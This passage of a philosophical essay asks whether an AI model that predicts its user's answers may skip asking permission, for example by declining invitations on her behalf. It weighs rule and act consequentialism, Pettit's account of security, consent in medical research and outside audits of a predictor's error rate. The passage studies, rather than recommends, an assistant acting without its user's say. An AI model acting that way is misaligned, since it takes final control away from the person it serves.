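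Still, Hare's reply doesn't support asking in this case. The woman said in writing yesterday that she wouldn't go, and a program can check that more reliably than it can judge her tastes. Designers using critical thinking would probably add an exemption for events she has recently refused in writing. They would keep the rule as it is where nobody can describe the safe cases so clearly in advance.

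### Rules that take on exceptions

Rule consequentialists go further than Hare and hold that obeying the best rule is what makes an act right. Brad Hooker's *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* finds an early version in George Berkeley, who wrote in 1712 that rules are framed for the good of mankind but that "our practice must be always shaped immediately by the rule". If the best rule is to ask about every invitation, then the assistant should ask about the breakfast, whatever good or harm asking does in that case.

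But this may not be the best rule. Smart reports an argument by the philosopher David Lyons that whenever breaking a rule would do more good, a rule that allows the exception would be better. The maker would start with "ask about invitations", then exempt sales breakfasts she has refused, then conferences in cities she can't reach, until the rule required a question only when asking did more good than not asking. It would then require exactly the acts that an act consequentialist would choose. Smart thinks no list of exceptions could cover every unforeseen case, so the only rule sure to match case-by-case judgment is "maximize probable benefit", which is the same as act consequentialism.

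Lyons also considered acts that are harmless only while few people do them, such as walking across a lawn. He would include a limit on numbers in the rule, so that people may cross if not too many others have. Smart points out that such cases need different treatment when each person has to plan without knowing what the others will do. Companies that skip permission prompts are in that position. Each may reasonably think that its own omissions won't affect public trust, and none can see how many others think the same. A fixed public rule would help there even if each omission were harmless by itself.

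Hooker replies in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000) that the best rules are those that would have the best results if nearly everyone accepted them, counting the burden of teaching them. A code with endless exceptions would be hard to learn, people would misapply it, often in their own favour, and nobody could rely on what others would do. So the best code has fairly few, fairly simple rules, including one that lets people break the others to prevent disaster. "Do whatever has the best results" would be a bad rule to teach, so the theory doesn't turn into act consequentialism.

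This reply is weaker for software than for people, because a program can learn ten thousand exceptions as easily as ten. But users still need to know what the program will do, and makers still gain from reading exceptions generously. A maker could always claim an exemption for cases where "the answer is known", but if the exemption covered only events the woman had refused in writing within the past month, she or an auditor could check whether it applied. The best rule for the assistant probably contains several exemptions that can be checked in this way, including one that would cover the breakfast.

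Even if the best rule did require the breakfast question, Smart would ask again why anyone should obey it. Hooker answers that he accepts rule consequentialism because it fits and explains people's considered moral convictions better than its rivals do, not because he starts from the aim of producing as much good as possible. That is a fair defence, but it relies on convictions about right and wrong, so someone who cares only about how well people's lives go can't use it. The theory can help her choose a rule, but once she has chosen, it adds no reason to follow the rule when doing so does no good.

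### Goods that calculation destroys

The third reply is that the critic's calculation leaves out the effects of calculating itself. In *Restrictive Consequentialism* (1986), the philosopher Philip Pettit and the economist Geoffrey Brennan argue that some benefits disappear if the person providing them keeps calculating whether to provide them. Someone who wants those benefits therefore has a consequentialist reason to stop calculating. Pettit extends the idea to rights in *The consequentialist can recognise rights* (1988).

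Suppose a neighbour takes in your letters and works out each morning whether opening them would do more good than harm. She has always decided that it wouldn't, so nobody has read your letters, but your privacy still depends on what she decides tomorrow. A neighbour who regards the letters as yours to open, and doesn't make the calculation, gives you a security that the first neighbour can't, even though both leave the letters sealed.

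Pettit (2023), in *A Morality Fit for Humans*, says the same of respect, friendship and honesty. If somebody helps you out of opportunism or even general benevolence, you get the help but not the friendship. To give you respect, they have to let you make certain decisions because you are an autonomous person. Pettit counts these goods as consequences of what people do, but he thinks they depend on the disposition behind the act as well as on the act itself. He also holds that consequentialism provides a test of which option is right, and that people needn't use this test to guide their choices.

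On this view, the woman is secure about her invitations only if the assistant would ask her even when its calculation went against asking. If it would decline without asking whenever it was sure of her answer, she was never secure, even on the days when it asked. The critic is then right that she loses nothing that day if the assistant skips the breakfast question. Her loss is in having an assistant that would skip it, and that loss has to be weighed against the burden of answering all the questions a more reliable assistant would ask.

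Sometimes the reliable assistant is clearly better. Suppose the woman spends five minutes a week, or 260 minutes a year, reading a summary only to check that the assistant hasn't answered any invitations without asking. If she knew that it never did, she could stop reading. That would save her more than five times the 50 minutes a year that the assistant's questions take, including predictable ones like the breakfast question.

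As with the borrowed book, the value of security beyond such savings depends on whether welfare consists of feelings or of getting what one wants. Pettit doesn't need to choose between these accounts because he thinks people value many things for their own sake. A strict welfarist has to choose, and may find that part of the argument relies on respect as a value of its own.

Pettit also requires a disposition to hold only across a suitable range of circumstances, so a friend who misses your birthday because her child is ill is still your friend. An assistant that asked about every invitation except those on a published list could therefore give the woman about as much security as one that asked about all of them. So could an assistant with standing permission to decline breakfasts, if she could withdraw that permission at any time, although in Yan's experiment the people who wrote such rules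 mostly chose to be asked. Security seems to require only that the assistant doesn't decide for itself when it may stop asking.

### Consent to medical research

The philosopher Alan Wertheimer considered the critic's question in a case with higher stakes. In *(Why) Should We Require Consent to Participation in Research?* (2014), he asks whether a state could legitimately make people take part in medical research. He finds that no simple principle rules it out. He examines the ideas that people shouldn't be treated merely as means, that their bodies are their own and that their autonomy deserves respect, and concludes that none is enough to support requiring consent.

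Slides from the NIH, the US government's medical research agency, show why Wertheimer took compulsion seriously. In 2012 he presented recruitment as a collective action problem, in which everyone gains if research goes ahead but some individuals do better by staying out. Governments use coercion to solve some problems of this kind, but not this one. About 3% of adult cancer patients joined studies. More than a fifth of the trials sponsored by the National Cancer Institute enrolled nobody, and only half reached the minimum number of participants needed for a meaningful result. These figures don't show how much of the shortage is due to the consent requirement, since people can also miss a trial because nobody tells them about it.

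Wertheimer nevertheless defends a general ban on compulsory participation. He separates first-order reasons, which apply to a particular act, from second-order reasons for having a rule. He thinks first-order reasons could sometimes justify forcing people into research, but that several second-order reasons together favour a rule against it. He therefore concedes most of what the critic says about the individual case.

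The same reasoning applies when researchers could predict a yes. Suppose a hospital wants to study leftover blood from a patient who has agreed to every study she has been asked about. Using it without asking might do no harm. But the researchers who needed the blood would also be the ones deciding whether her consent was predictable, and a law with an exemption for predictable consent would rely on their judgment every time.

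In *Utilitarianism and Research Ethics*, Eyal makes a similar case for the right to refuse. A rule that gives people the final say over their own bodies may do the most good in the long run, even though they don't benefit from it in every case. He adds that a utilitarian might turn away a willing volunteer from a very dangerous study, because her injury could damage public trust. Concern for the practice can therefore justify overriding a person's consent as well as requiring it.

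Sachs (2015), in *Two kinds of rule regulating human subjects research*, thinks lawmakers have to consider a rule's consequences before adopting it, unless the rule is designed to enforce ethics. On this view, if researchers have a duty to ask, a law that enforces the duty needs no further defence. But a welfarist has to look at the consequences of asking to decide whether researchers have that duty.

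### A predictor that spots exceptions better than people

Much of the case for simple rules is that people are bad at spotting exceptions. A predictor might be better at it, but that isn't enough to justify dropping the question, because the alternative to the predictor's judgment is the woman's own answer. Suppose a human secretary would wrongly decline one invitation in ten and the assistant only one in 50. The woman still loses an average of ten minutes each time the assistant declines without asking, while a question takes one minute.

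Suppose a later version is wrong about one invitation in 5,000. Not asking then loses her an average of six seconds per invitation, and a rule that makes it ask about all 50 wastes about 45 minutes of her time a year. Smart would drop the rule, and so would Hare, since this version is close to his archangel when it predicts her answers to invitations. Hooker could accept an exemption for it as long as people could tell which assistants qualified.

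The conclusion then depends on who establishes that the error rate is one in 5,000. The assistant can't certify itself, and its maker has the data but gains from a smoother product. Smart's example of biased calculation is a man deciding whether to divorce, who exaggerates his unhappiness and underestimates the harm to his children. A company estimating how much its customers mind is in much the same position. The woman can't establish the rate either, because she doesn't see the invitations.

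An outside auditor could measure a predictor's accuracy by spreading audit questions across its users. If 1,000 people each answered two questions about invitations and none of the 2,000 answers showed a mistake, the auditor could be 95% sure that the average error rate was below about one in 670, which is low enough to stop asking. But the auditor would have to repeat the exercise as people's tastes and the model changed, so a predictor can be exempted from asking only if somebody keeps asking a sample of its users.

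A practice with a low average error rate can also be bad for a few people. Suppose the assistant makes no mistakes for 990 of the 1,000 users and is wrong about one invitation in ten for the other ten. Its average error rate is one in 1,000. Dropping the question saves 50,000 minutes altogether, but the ten lose 2,500 minutes each, or 25,000 in total. Someone who only adds up minutes should still drop the question. Someone who gives extra weight to large losses might not, and could instead have the assistant ask each new user about a few dozen invitations before it starts answering for them, which would identify most of the ten.

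### The four defences side by side

The table compares what each defence supports with what might serve the same purpose without asking every time. The last column assumes that the predictor is always right, and that its maker, its users and the public all know this.

| Defence | What it supports | What may serve as well | With perfect and known accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catching errors nobody notices | Asking about every decision of certain kinds, where a mistake would be serious and either hidden or permanent | A summary she reads, if she can still undo the act | Fails |
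| Correcting the predictor | Asking about a random sample, weighted towards results she never sees | Later review; for visible mistakes, her own reversals | Fails, if the accuracy is certain to last |
| Practice in deciding | Occasional full decisions, with the prediction hidden | Making some decisions without the assistant | Survives for decisions she may one day face alone |
| Trust | A visible, reliable rule for acts that people regard as theirs | Disclosure with an easy refusal; standing permission with clear limits | Survives in part |

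Practice survives because it never depended on the predictor's mistakes, but it supports the fewest questions of the four.

The argument from trust only partly survives perfect prediction, because different fears lie behind it. If everyone knew that a hospital predicted patients' answers perfectly, nobody would need to see it ask to tell it from a careless one, and nobody would stay away for fear of unwanted treatment. The colleague whose book somebody borrowed without asking might still be annoyed. The security Pettit describes would also matter less, since an assistant that always does what a person would have said never acts against her wishes about the outcome. She would still lack the final say over what it does, and whether that makes her life go worse depends again on the account of welfare.
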